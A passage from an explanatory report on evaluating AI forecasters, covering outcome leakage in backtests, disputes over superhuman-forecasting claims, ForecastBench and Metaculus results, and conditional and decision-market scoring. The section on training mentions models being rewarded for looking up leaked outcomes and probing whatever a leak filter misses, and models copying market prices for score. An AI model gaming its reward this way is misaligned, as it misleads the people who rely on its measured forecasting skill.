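One reference is a second model whose training data cannot include any of the outcomes but whose knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. Suppose the suspect model scores 0.15 on questions resolved before its training cutoff and 0.22 on those resolved after it, while the clean model scores 0.20 and 0.23 on the same questions. The suspect model's score worsens by 0.07, and outdated knowledge accounts for 0.03 of that. The remaining 0.04 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.19. A poorly matched reference makes the estimate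 unreliable. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reference, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better match had shown no significant leakage.

The other point of comparison is the model's training cutoff. The model's general knowledge should fade gradually around that date, but its memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. This comparison measures leakage only near the cutoff, and only if the cutoff date is correct.

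A simple model of recall shows where to look. Zhang and Stadie assume that a forecaster with some memory of the outcome reports

P = (1 − w)h + wY,

where h is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is the strength of the memory. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)², and leakage improves it by the original score times w(2 − w). If the honest forecast for an event that happened was 30%, its Brier score is 0.49. A memory of strength one half moves the forecast to 65% and the score to 0.12. Half the memory therefore yields three quarters of the benefit. The benefit is also largest where the honest forecast was badly wrong, which means that leakage makes a model look good at predicting surprises.

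They tested this by training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same text, except that invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One report on a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. There was no effect on questions without reports.

The jump at the cutoff also appeared where it should, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy had also learned to lean towards "no". This made its forecasts worse on later questions, and its forecasts on earlier questions looked better by comparison, so a correction based on the jump can be too large.

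On commercial models, the adjustment removed most of the apparent leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared five models with a matched reference and found no significant leakage in any of them. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. The tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11, so leakage of 0.03 would probably have gone undetected, even though it would exceed the whole gain from training in the Polymarket experiment.

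### The claims of superhuman forecasting

In 2024 several papers reported that language models forecast as well as people or better. Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made the strongest claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, whose forecaster used two GPT-4o prompts and a basic search. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* disputed this paper and three others. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and acknowledged that such a simple superhuman forecaster would make much of its own work obsolete.

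It objected that Phan and colleagues' results had not held up on another set of questions that Halawi tried, that later information had contaminated the test, and that the system beat the human crowd only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Hsieh and colleagues compared crowd forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date, and relied on Google's date filter to keep the models from seeing what had happened in between.

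FutureSearch's other two complaints were unrelated to leakage. Schoenegger and colleagues had used only 31 questions and counted forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. By that standard, the human crowd's score of 0.19 would count as equivalent to that of someone who always said 50%. FutureSearch thought highly of Halawi and colleagues' study but considered its title misleading. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149, and Halawi and colleagues had themselves called a difference of 0.02 large.

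The criticised papers have some defence. Phan and colleagues used a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. FutureSearch had accused Phan and colleagues of comparing their system with five random users instead of the Metaculus crowd, but withdrew that accusation after readers pointed out that it had misread the paper. Paleka and colleagues, who also criticise these claims, admit that they have no proof that fixing the flaws would lower the scores. But those who claim superhuman accuracy have to prove it, and filtering out obvious leaks isn't enough to do so.

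According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, later claims of parity with superforecasters also rest on backtests, while in live contests in mid-2025 professional forecasters still clearly beat the best bots. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater and measures its leakage. Several agents search the news independently, and a supervisor looks up whatever they disagree about. A final step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On ForecastBench, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

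Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of the search results leaked the outcome, using an AI judge that also raised many false alarms. They found no material effect on the scores. The share of questions affected can be much higher than the share of results. If an agent reads 20 results per question and the leaks are scattered at random, 28% of the questions will have at least one leak. In practice leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which lowers that share.

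Better evidence comes from their harder test of 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The program did slightly worse than the market price, though averaging its forecasts with the price beat the price alone. Widespread leakage would have let the program beat the market easily, so this result suggests that few answers leaked. A few leaks could still explain the small improvement from averaging. Stadie worked on both this system and the method for correcting scores.

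### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can prevent most search leaks by freezing the evidence, as Chandak and colleagues did with monthly snapshots of news sites. *ForecastGym*'s stored search results are safer still, because the outcome could not affect what the search engine returned. An AI judge flagged leaks in them at a rate of 3%, mostly by mistake or because the answer was already public on the forecast date, compared with 18% for the later, filtered searches. But nobody can go back and store results for questions from earlier years. An ordinary archive can cover those years but holds fewer sources, and a modern search program may still rank its old articles by what later became important. Older or simpler search methods avoid this but find worse articles.

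Judges that detect leaks can be used with the live web, but they also discard good evidence. The filter in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) removed 320 of 341 leaking results, and about 1.5% of the results it kept were leaks. It also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of the clean ones, so the forecaster had less evidence than it would have had in real use. A judge can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Suppose an article said that a deal was close, and the newspaper updated it after the talks collapsed. The judge discards the page, so the forecaster never sees the misleading report that it would have read before the update.

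The safest way to prevent leakage from a model's memory is to test only on events after the model's release, as Chandak and colleagues did. This leaves fewer questions, and a fair comparison of several models has to use events after the newest one's release. As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated training cutoff.

Even a clean split leaves one distortion, because all the questions come from the same period of history. Suppose many of the answers depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who says 50% on those questions gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who treats a single party's victory as certain scores 0 or 1, which is worse on average but gives an even chance of ranking first. If researchers backtest many models and pick the best, they may therefore pick one that was overconfident and lucky. Testing across several separate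 periods with different starting dates makes that less likely.

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. ChronoGPT is a family of such models, with one version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. A forecast dated May 2015 uses the version whose training text ends in December 2014, so later events can't influence it. However, each version has only about 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 106 billion for the model in AlphaBet. Building a stronger one means repeating the most expensive stage of training for every date, and earlier dates leave less text to train on. A larger model is not always better, since ChronoGPT has matched a much larger Llama model at predicting next-day stock returns.

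Small models trained only on old text are already useful as controls. Arunkumar and colleagues gave several models only a calendar quarter and asked whether US growth in it had been above or below 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which would be 50% for guessing. Some models that could not have known most of the answers reached 64%, because strong and weak years come in runs and a model can beat chance by recognizing the era. A tester who used 50% as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that these models remembered the answers. Six of seven modern models still did significantly better than the date-matched ChronoGPT versions, which is good evidence that they remembered some outcomes.

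It is harder to establish whether that memory improves actual forecasts. When the models read Federal Reserve documents to help estimate GDP growth, those that might have seen the outcome in training were at most a few percent more accurate. But with only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 9%.

### What leakage does in training

Leakage in a test makes a model look better than it is. In training, the same leak changes what the model learns, because a forecast earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or looked it up.

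Suppose a model can search either for background or for reports of the outcome itself. Searching for background gives it an average Brier score of 0.20. If a misdated article reveals the answer to one question in five, searching for the outcome gives a score of 0 on those questions and 0.24 on the rest, where the model has little other evidence. The average is 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192, so training favours searching for outcomes. In real use no such articles exist, and the habit would worsen the score from 0.20 to 0.24. With these numbers, training favours searching for background once fewer than one question in six leaks. A filter therefore doesn't have to be perfect to protect training, although a model under training will look for whatever the filter misses.

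Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the reward. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, if an event happened, a memory of strength 0.1 improves the score of a 30% forecast by 0.09, nine times the average penalty for a ten-point error. If the questions predate the model's training cutoff, most of the reward may therefore go to strengthening faint memories. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models had larger gaps and cleaner explanations, which fits this account because developers had rewarded those models for right answers. The evidence is weak, though, because they tested only three reasoning models, which differed from the other six models in many ways.

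Even questions that don't leak their own answers can reveal the answers to others. Training a model on who won an election, for example, gives it information about who won the primaries. Training in date order prevents this, but by the time the model reaches a question about December, it has been trained on what happened in November. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model is then trained only in short-range forecasting, whatever the dates of the questions.

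A reader of FutureSearch's article proposed a larger version of the experiment. A company with old copies of the web could train a big model on text from before 2014, then reward it for forecasting the following decade. This would remove the limit a recent cutoff places on training questions, so the model could practise on questions such as what a pension reform did five years later. FutureSearch replied that the model would learn partly to forecast and partly how the decade turned out. The reader thought that was acceptable as long as it learned some of each. Testing the model on events after the last training question could show how much it had learned to forecast, but the test could cover only the years the trainer was willing to leave out of training.

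## Live tests: benchmarks and tournaments on open questions

Answers can't leak in live tests because the questions are still open. But good human forecasters are expensive, and a model with web access can look up betting odds on the same question. In 2026 the best AI systems did about as well as top human forecasters in live contests, though there is a different reason to doubt each result.

Most of the leading entrants are scaffolds built around general-purpose models, so the results bear only indirectly on training.

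### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. A program generates the other half, the dataset questions, from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic data and counts of riots. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its recent 30-day average. Dataset questions can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away.

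Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who were given easier questions. For a market question, ForecastBench takes the entrant's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the price was 60%, an entrant said 70%, and the event happened. The price scores 0.16 and the entrant 0.09, so the entrant's adjusted score is −0.07. An entrant who matches that day's price gets zero, however hard the question is.

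For dataset questions, which have no market price, ForecastBench fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. If forecasters who average 0.15 elsewhere average 0.30 on the Philippine riots question, the model counts it as 0.15 harder than usual and subtracts 0.15 from everyone's score on it. ForecastBench can then compare two entrants who answered none of the same questions through others who share questions with both. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters. Its rank therefore depended entirely on these indirect comparisons.

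The links assume that each model's skill stays constant. But a model's knowledge of the news goes out of date, and if its scores worsen as a result, the calculation attributes the drop to harder questions and overrates newer entrants. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving out models more than a year past their training cutoff.

To make the adjusted scores look like ordinary Brier scores, ForecastBench adds back an average difficulty. Since March 2026 it has then converted the result to a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

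(1 − √B) × 100,

where B is the average Brier score. Perfect foresight earns 100, and always saying 50% earns 50. In March the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became an index of 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9.

Kučinskas and colleagues claimed that ForecastBench's index was strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, conceded the error after a reader objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects 58 points if she reports 70% (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30) and 70 points if she reports 100%. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the leaderboard ranking isn't affected. But if a developer used the index of each answer as a training reward, the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

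### The July 2026 claim of parity

In October 2025 superforecasters led the ForecastBench leaderboard with a score of 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, then the best model, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By March 2026 the estimate had moved to May 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

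The top AI entrant was a system from Cassi AI that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its one-sided p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standards, but that does not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

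Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The top three came from Torchcast, a company that combines commercial models with some it has trained itself. The announcement includes no score for Torchcast's system without that training, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

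The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical link to them weakens with time, and that many of the margins of error overlap substantially. It judged the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

A week later, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that steadily improving machines were competing with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams consistently beat individuals. The company had made related criticisms in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which says that an average of about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, under severe time pressure, while even a basic job for a client uses at least 16. AI developers also now know exactly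 which statistics the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but its description of the human side is largely accurate. The July result therefore concerns skilled individuals whose separate forecasts were combined, not the best that people can do with time and discussion. The age of the forecasts could also distort the comparison in either direction. People may forecast better in 2026 than in 2024, partly because they can use AI for research. But the difficulty adjustment assumes that markets are as easy to beat as they were in 2024. If AI traders have since made prices more accurate, today's entrants face a harder test than the superforecasters did.

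New human forecasts would settle part of this dispute. The institute announced another superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results from it by early October.

### Credit for beating the price

The leaderboard that supports the parity claim lets entrants use any tools, and it gives them the market's own forecast for each market question, usually about ten days old. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying can earn a good score without any knowledge of India or Pakistan. The original scoring also encouraged copying, because ForecastBench scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast.

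In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous forum user Dominus used ForecastBench's published forecasts and scoring code to calculate these figures for the value of copying on market questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without a price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with a price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
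| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without a market price, the test models did barely better than always forecasting 50%. With one, they improved greatly but still did worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. Measured against copying the price, only 5.7 of the 76.6 points scored by Cassi's system can be credited to it. The superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so the same deduction applies to their score.

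Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, a few of the hundreds of forecasters with no advantage over the market would appear to beat it by luck.

The benchmark's own documents confirm how it scores market questions and that entrants see old prices. They do not confirm the counts, which rest on one pseudonymous author's calculations. (Dominus says that ForecastBench replaces missing forecasts with 50%, whereas Karger and colleagues' paper says that it uses the crowd forecast on market questions. The rule may have changed, and in any case the reanalysis excludes these replacements.)

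The headline claim also overstates what the test showed. Dominus writes that the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the adjusted score compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and scores 0.0076 better. An entrant who copied the price in the question would therefore lose this comparison. The total of 527 is also far more than the 273 entries on the leaderboard, and may include ForecastBench's test models that saw no price. In a fairer count from the same post, which uses only leaderboard entries and the price in the question, 204 of the 273 scored no better than an entrant copying that price would have. Dominus did not test how many of those differences could be luck.

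The finding that nobody beat the market is weaker still. If only one of the 527 entrants had a real advantage, that entrant would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 (0.05 / 527) to pass the correction. Dominus estimated p-values by redrawing each entrant's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible value was 0.0005, and a single excellent forecaster could not have passed. At least six entrants would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass.

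Before the correction, two entrants were ahead of the market by more than luck would easily explain.

| Entrant | Adjusted Brier score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, whose place in the benchmark never depended on their score, but less fair for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for doing well on many of the same questions.

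The scores in the table are too imprecise to establish which of the two is better. Cassi's lead is 0.0047, but combining the two margins of error gives a rough interval from 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. That range is wide enough to include the entire gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. The main limit on precision is the superforecasters' score, because half of it depends on market questions, and only 57 of their 90 have resolved.

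Dominus also found that Brier Index figures from different months aren't comparable. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back had risen by more than a third as new questions resolved. When the scores are converted back to remove this distortion, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 in both months, while the best AI went from about 0.002 worse than the market in April to 0.022 better in August, so the AI progress in those months isn't an artefact of the scale.

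According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The test was a backtest, with controls on the information available to the model. The AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify when the market was wrong. The system's explanation for one forecast included a statement that it relied heavily on market-based trackers, so a tie is about what one would expect.

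Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than interest rate futures on the Fed's rate decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's favourite example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it moved up. The Fed did cut. But if the right forecast was 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have scored better 92% of the time, by only 0.0064. The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so even the two-year record covers only about 16 decisions.

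### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids ForecastBench's extrapolation by giving people and machines the same questions in the same week. From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

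For a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots gave yes a 60% probability, the professionals gave it 70%, and the answer was yes, the bots score −15.4.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
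| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots assigned roughly 82% as much probability to the actual outcomes as the professionals did in the second quarter of 2025, and roughly 99% as much in spring 2026. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, and then most of the gap disappeared. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as reporting that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, but the spring result contradicts this.

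The intervals also imply that the typical spread of scores across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Either bots and professionals now make much more similar forecasts, or the spring questions left less room to disagree. With a spread of 18, confirming a real lead of 1.25 points would take about 850 shared questions, far more than the 99 available.

Other details favour the professionals. They did better on 64% of the questions, although the bots often won by larger margins. In an individual ranking, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The best bot alone lost to the professional team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2, so anyone using a single bot should expect worse results than the headline figure. Adding weaker bots beyond the first ten made the team worse.

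The conditions gave each side different advantages. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench. The bots could not see those forecasts or comments, but they forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, when the most recent news was available.

In Metaculus' survey of bot makers, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later model, and nine used GPT-5.4. The scaffold also seems to matter more than before. Metaculus enters bots that run a general-purpose model with one standard prompt and a news search. In earlier seasons one of these usually finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th. Better general models and better research could explain the whole improvement without any special training on resolved questions.

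### A cup win and real money

The Metaculus Cup is less controlled but better known. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In the summer, AIs took first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the summer winner and said he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to the Hindustan Times. His bot beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

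In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But one win is weak evidence of superiority. The Cup has about 50 questions per season, and many of the leaders change from one season to the next. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that finished in the top ten in spring, was 40th partway through the summer, and only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AIs held five of the top ten places on 20 August. If those ten contenders had been equally good, an AI would have had a 50% chance of winning.

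The Cup also rewards forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that updates its forecasts constantly has an advantage over volunteers with jobs. Constant updating is useful in practice, but it can raise a bot's score without making it better at anticipating how a political crisis will unfold.

The three contests measure different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

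| Contest | Human side | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters in 2024, mostly working alone | Different for humans and AI | No clear difference |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Ten professionals who could confer | The same 99 for both | Professionals slightly ahead, not significant |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Volunteers of varying skill | About 50 | AI first, second and fifth |

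Together they make it unlikely that top human forecasters still have the large lead they had in mid-2025, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. There is little evidence about forecasts over several years, because few of ForecastBench's long-range questions have resolved and all the questions in the Metaculus contests resolve within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still do better than AI over years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

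Trading profits are another kind of live evidence. A trader bets before the outcome is known and makes money only by forecasting more accurately than the market price, so copying that price earns nothing. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch's AI had made 6% on $100,000 since June. FutureSearch also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%.

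These examples include only traders who succeeded, not those who lost their $35 and were never interviewed. Whatever the strategy, someone with no skill who bets at fair odds has at most a 35 / 1,940,000 chance, or about 1 in 55,000, of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If a million people tried, luck alone could produce up to about 18 such winners on average. Skill is a more natural explanation for a developer with a working forecasting system, but estimating how much it contributed to his profit would require a full list of his bets and those of everyone who tried something similar. FutureSearch's 6% gain is too small, and was made over too short a time, to rule out luck.

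Even a genuine profit may not come from better judgment. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out the right probability, and then can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. Preseen's developer said he could not repeat his success because his bot had already taken the easy profits and rivals had arrived with similar bots. Much of his profit seems to have come from markets that few skilled traders were watching.

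### Politics, geopolitics and economics

The overall scores combine questions about wars and elections with questions about sport and temperature records. Good Judgment objects that even ForecastBench's market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Metaculus' spring report breaks the results down by type of answer, not by subject. The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers and lost by 2.5 on yes/no questions. Economic questions often have numerical answers, so the bots could have an advantage in economics, but there were only 27 numerical questions and Metaculus warns against reading much into the difference.

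Other evidence of strength in economics is just as limited. Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament, but the system in the *Financial Times* test only matched the market on interest rates. Astral Codex Ten guesses that bots are very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close, though by then he was working with Preseen.

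*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) breaks down results by subject, but its backtest is small and uses older models. It covers 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered each question once from memory and once with ten news excerpts from before the question's creation date. These are GPT-5's results.

| Subject | Correct, no news | Correct, with news | Brier score, no news | Brier score, with news |
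|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 64% | 72% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Finance | 56% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

With 25 questions per subject, each answer changes the accuracy by four points, so the eight-point gain in politics comes from a net two questions. The strong result in geopolitics may be due more to the questions than to the model's skill. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 84% (21 out of 25) without news. If 21 of the events didn't happen, a forecaster who always answered "no" would have done as well. Karkar and Chopra don't report what share of the questions resolved "no", or any human scores.

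Some of their Brier scores can't be right either. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would be 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in a "no", which was then scored as the probability of a "yes".

News did not always help. When asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, one model correctly answered "no" from memory, but switched to "yes" after reading headlines from April and May that such tariffs were likely. With news, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Brier scores worsened from 0.22 to 0.26 in politics and from 0.12 to 0.15 in geopolitics, while GPT-5's improved slightly in both. The difference could be luck with so few questions, but mistaking a threatened tariff for an enacted one matters to anyone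 using a model to follow trade policy.

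## Evidence on causes: conditional questions, simulated worlds and social experiments

None of the tournament questions were about the effect of a policy. The closest equivalent on forecasting sites is a conditional question, such as how likely a recession is if a tariff takes effect. Even a correct answer can mislead a minister who is considering the tariff, because it doesn't show how much the tariff would change the chance of a recession.

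### A correct forecast that misleads

Suppose a country is about to hold an election. There is a 40% chance that its economy is bad, and the economy will be in the same state next year whoever wins. Voters punish the government for a bad economy, so the challenger has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 30% chance if it is good. On average, 100 such elections would turn out as follows.

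| | Challenger wins | Challenger loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad economy next year | 32 | 8 |
| Good economy next year | 18 | 42 |

A bad economy follows 32 of the challenger's 50 wins and 8 of the 50 losses. The correct forecasts for a bad economy are therefore 64% if the challenger wins and 16% if the challenger loses. A voter who interpreted the difference as a causal effect would think electing the challenger raises the risk of a bad economy by 48 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

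Scoring doesn't correct the mistake. A forecaster who reports 64% and 16% has an expected Brier score of 0.182. Another who knows that the challenger makes no difference, and so answers 40% in both cases, has a worse expected score of 0.240. Rewarding a model for its scores on questions like this would push it away from the answer the voter needs. The score works as designed, because the question is about what tends to follow a win, not what a win would change.

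In this example, the problem is easy to fix by adding the state of the economy on election day to the condition. If the economy is bad that day, it will be bad next year whoever wins, and the 48-point difference disappears. More generally, a conditional forecast gives the causal answer once the condition covers everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. Ten yes/no background facts make 1,024 combinations for each choice. Few people would forecast them all, but a language model could do so with little compute.

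It is hard to know which facts to include. Leaving out one common cause brings the error back, and including a consequence of the choice creates a different error. If the challenger's budget would cause a recession, comparing only cases with the same budget would hide that effect. Most of the 1,024 combinations will also never occur, so the forecasts for them can't be checked against outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently in part because they misunderstood what a condition was. It does not seem to have published the figures. Its experts expect gradual improvement, but in 2026 they still thought models were worse at this than top superforecasters. The institute could use this skill in its own work, which includes conditional forecasts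 on policies for reducing nuclear risk, according to *About FRI*.

Companies already sell such forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't rule out misleading forecasts. The misleading pair of 64% and 16% is consistent, since the two average to the overall chance of 40%.

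### Scoring the plan that nobody tried

If the condition doesn't come true, the site annuls the question and nobody gets a score. For a condition with a 5% chance, that happens 19 times out of 20. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 60% from one who says 70% took 336 outcomes in the earlier example, so it would take about 6,700 questions with conditions this unlikely. Even when the condition comes true, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without it.

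Because nobody observes the outcome of the option not taken, forecasters also have a reason to lie if officials act on what they say. Here the forecast changes which plan officials try, whereas in the bank run it changed the outcome directly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the results of each option, the organisation takes the option with the best price, and the organiser refunds the bets on the others.

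An adviser might privately think that plan A has a 60% chance of shortening hospital waiting lists and plan B only 10%. The ministry will adopt whichever plan she rates higher and score only her forecast for that plan, using the Brier score, where lower is better. If she is honest, the ministry adopts A and her expected score is 0.24. If she puts A at 5% and B at 10%, it adopts B and her expected score is 0.09. She therefore expects a better score if she steers the ministry away from the plan she thinks is better, and her false forecast about A is never scored because A is not adopted.

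Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proved in 2011 that randomising the decision can restore the incentive to be honest, provided that every option has some chance of adoption. The organiser then divides the score for the adopted plan by the chance it had. Say the ministry adopts the plan she rates higher 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. A score on the less favoured plan is multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely that plan is adopted. Her expected score is therefore the sum of the Brier scores for both plans, whichever one the ministry prefers. If she is honest, she expects 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The lie about A now adds a penalty of (0.60 − 0.05)², or 0.30, which brings her total to 0.63.

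The lottery also avoids the problem in the election example, because the economy can't influence a choice made at random. Any systematic difference in results must then come from the plans.

But the ministry has to adopt a plan it believes is worse once in every 20 decisions. Lowering the chance to 1% makes this easier to accept, but it also raises the multiplier to 100, so a few rare cases dominate everyone's record. It is hard to imagine a cabinet drawing lots over a war. Governments do draw lots over smaller things, such as which schools try a new reading programme first, and a simulation can run both branches.

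### Two histories of the same world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a benchmark built on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer-controlled civilisations found cities, research technologies and fight one another over hundreds of turns. The researchers froze 11 games at turn 60 and gave forecasters a written report on each, with about 300 lines of tables and events plus a series of maps. In one game, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities and 261 gold, and two of its four rivals have effectively collapsed.

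The questions come in matched pairs, such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240 and how many they will have. There are 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, with answers due every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. For a numerical question, the forecaster gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the predicted result. Lee and colleagues score these with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the actual value. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single-number forecast equals the size of its error. They divide each score by a fixed range for the quantity (40 for cities, 60 for technologies, 2,000 for gold).

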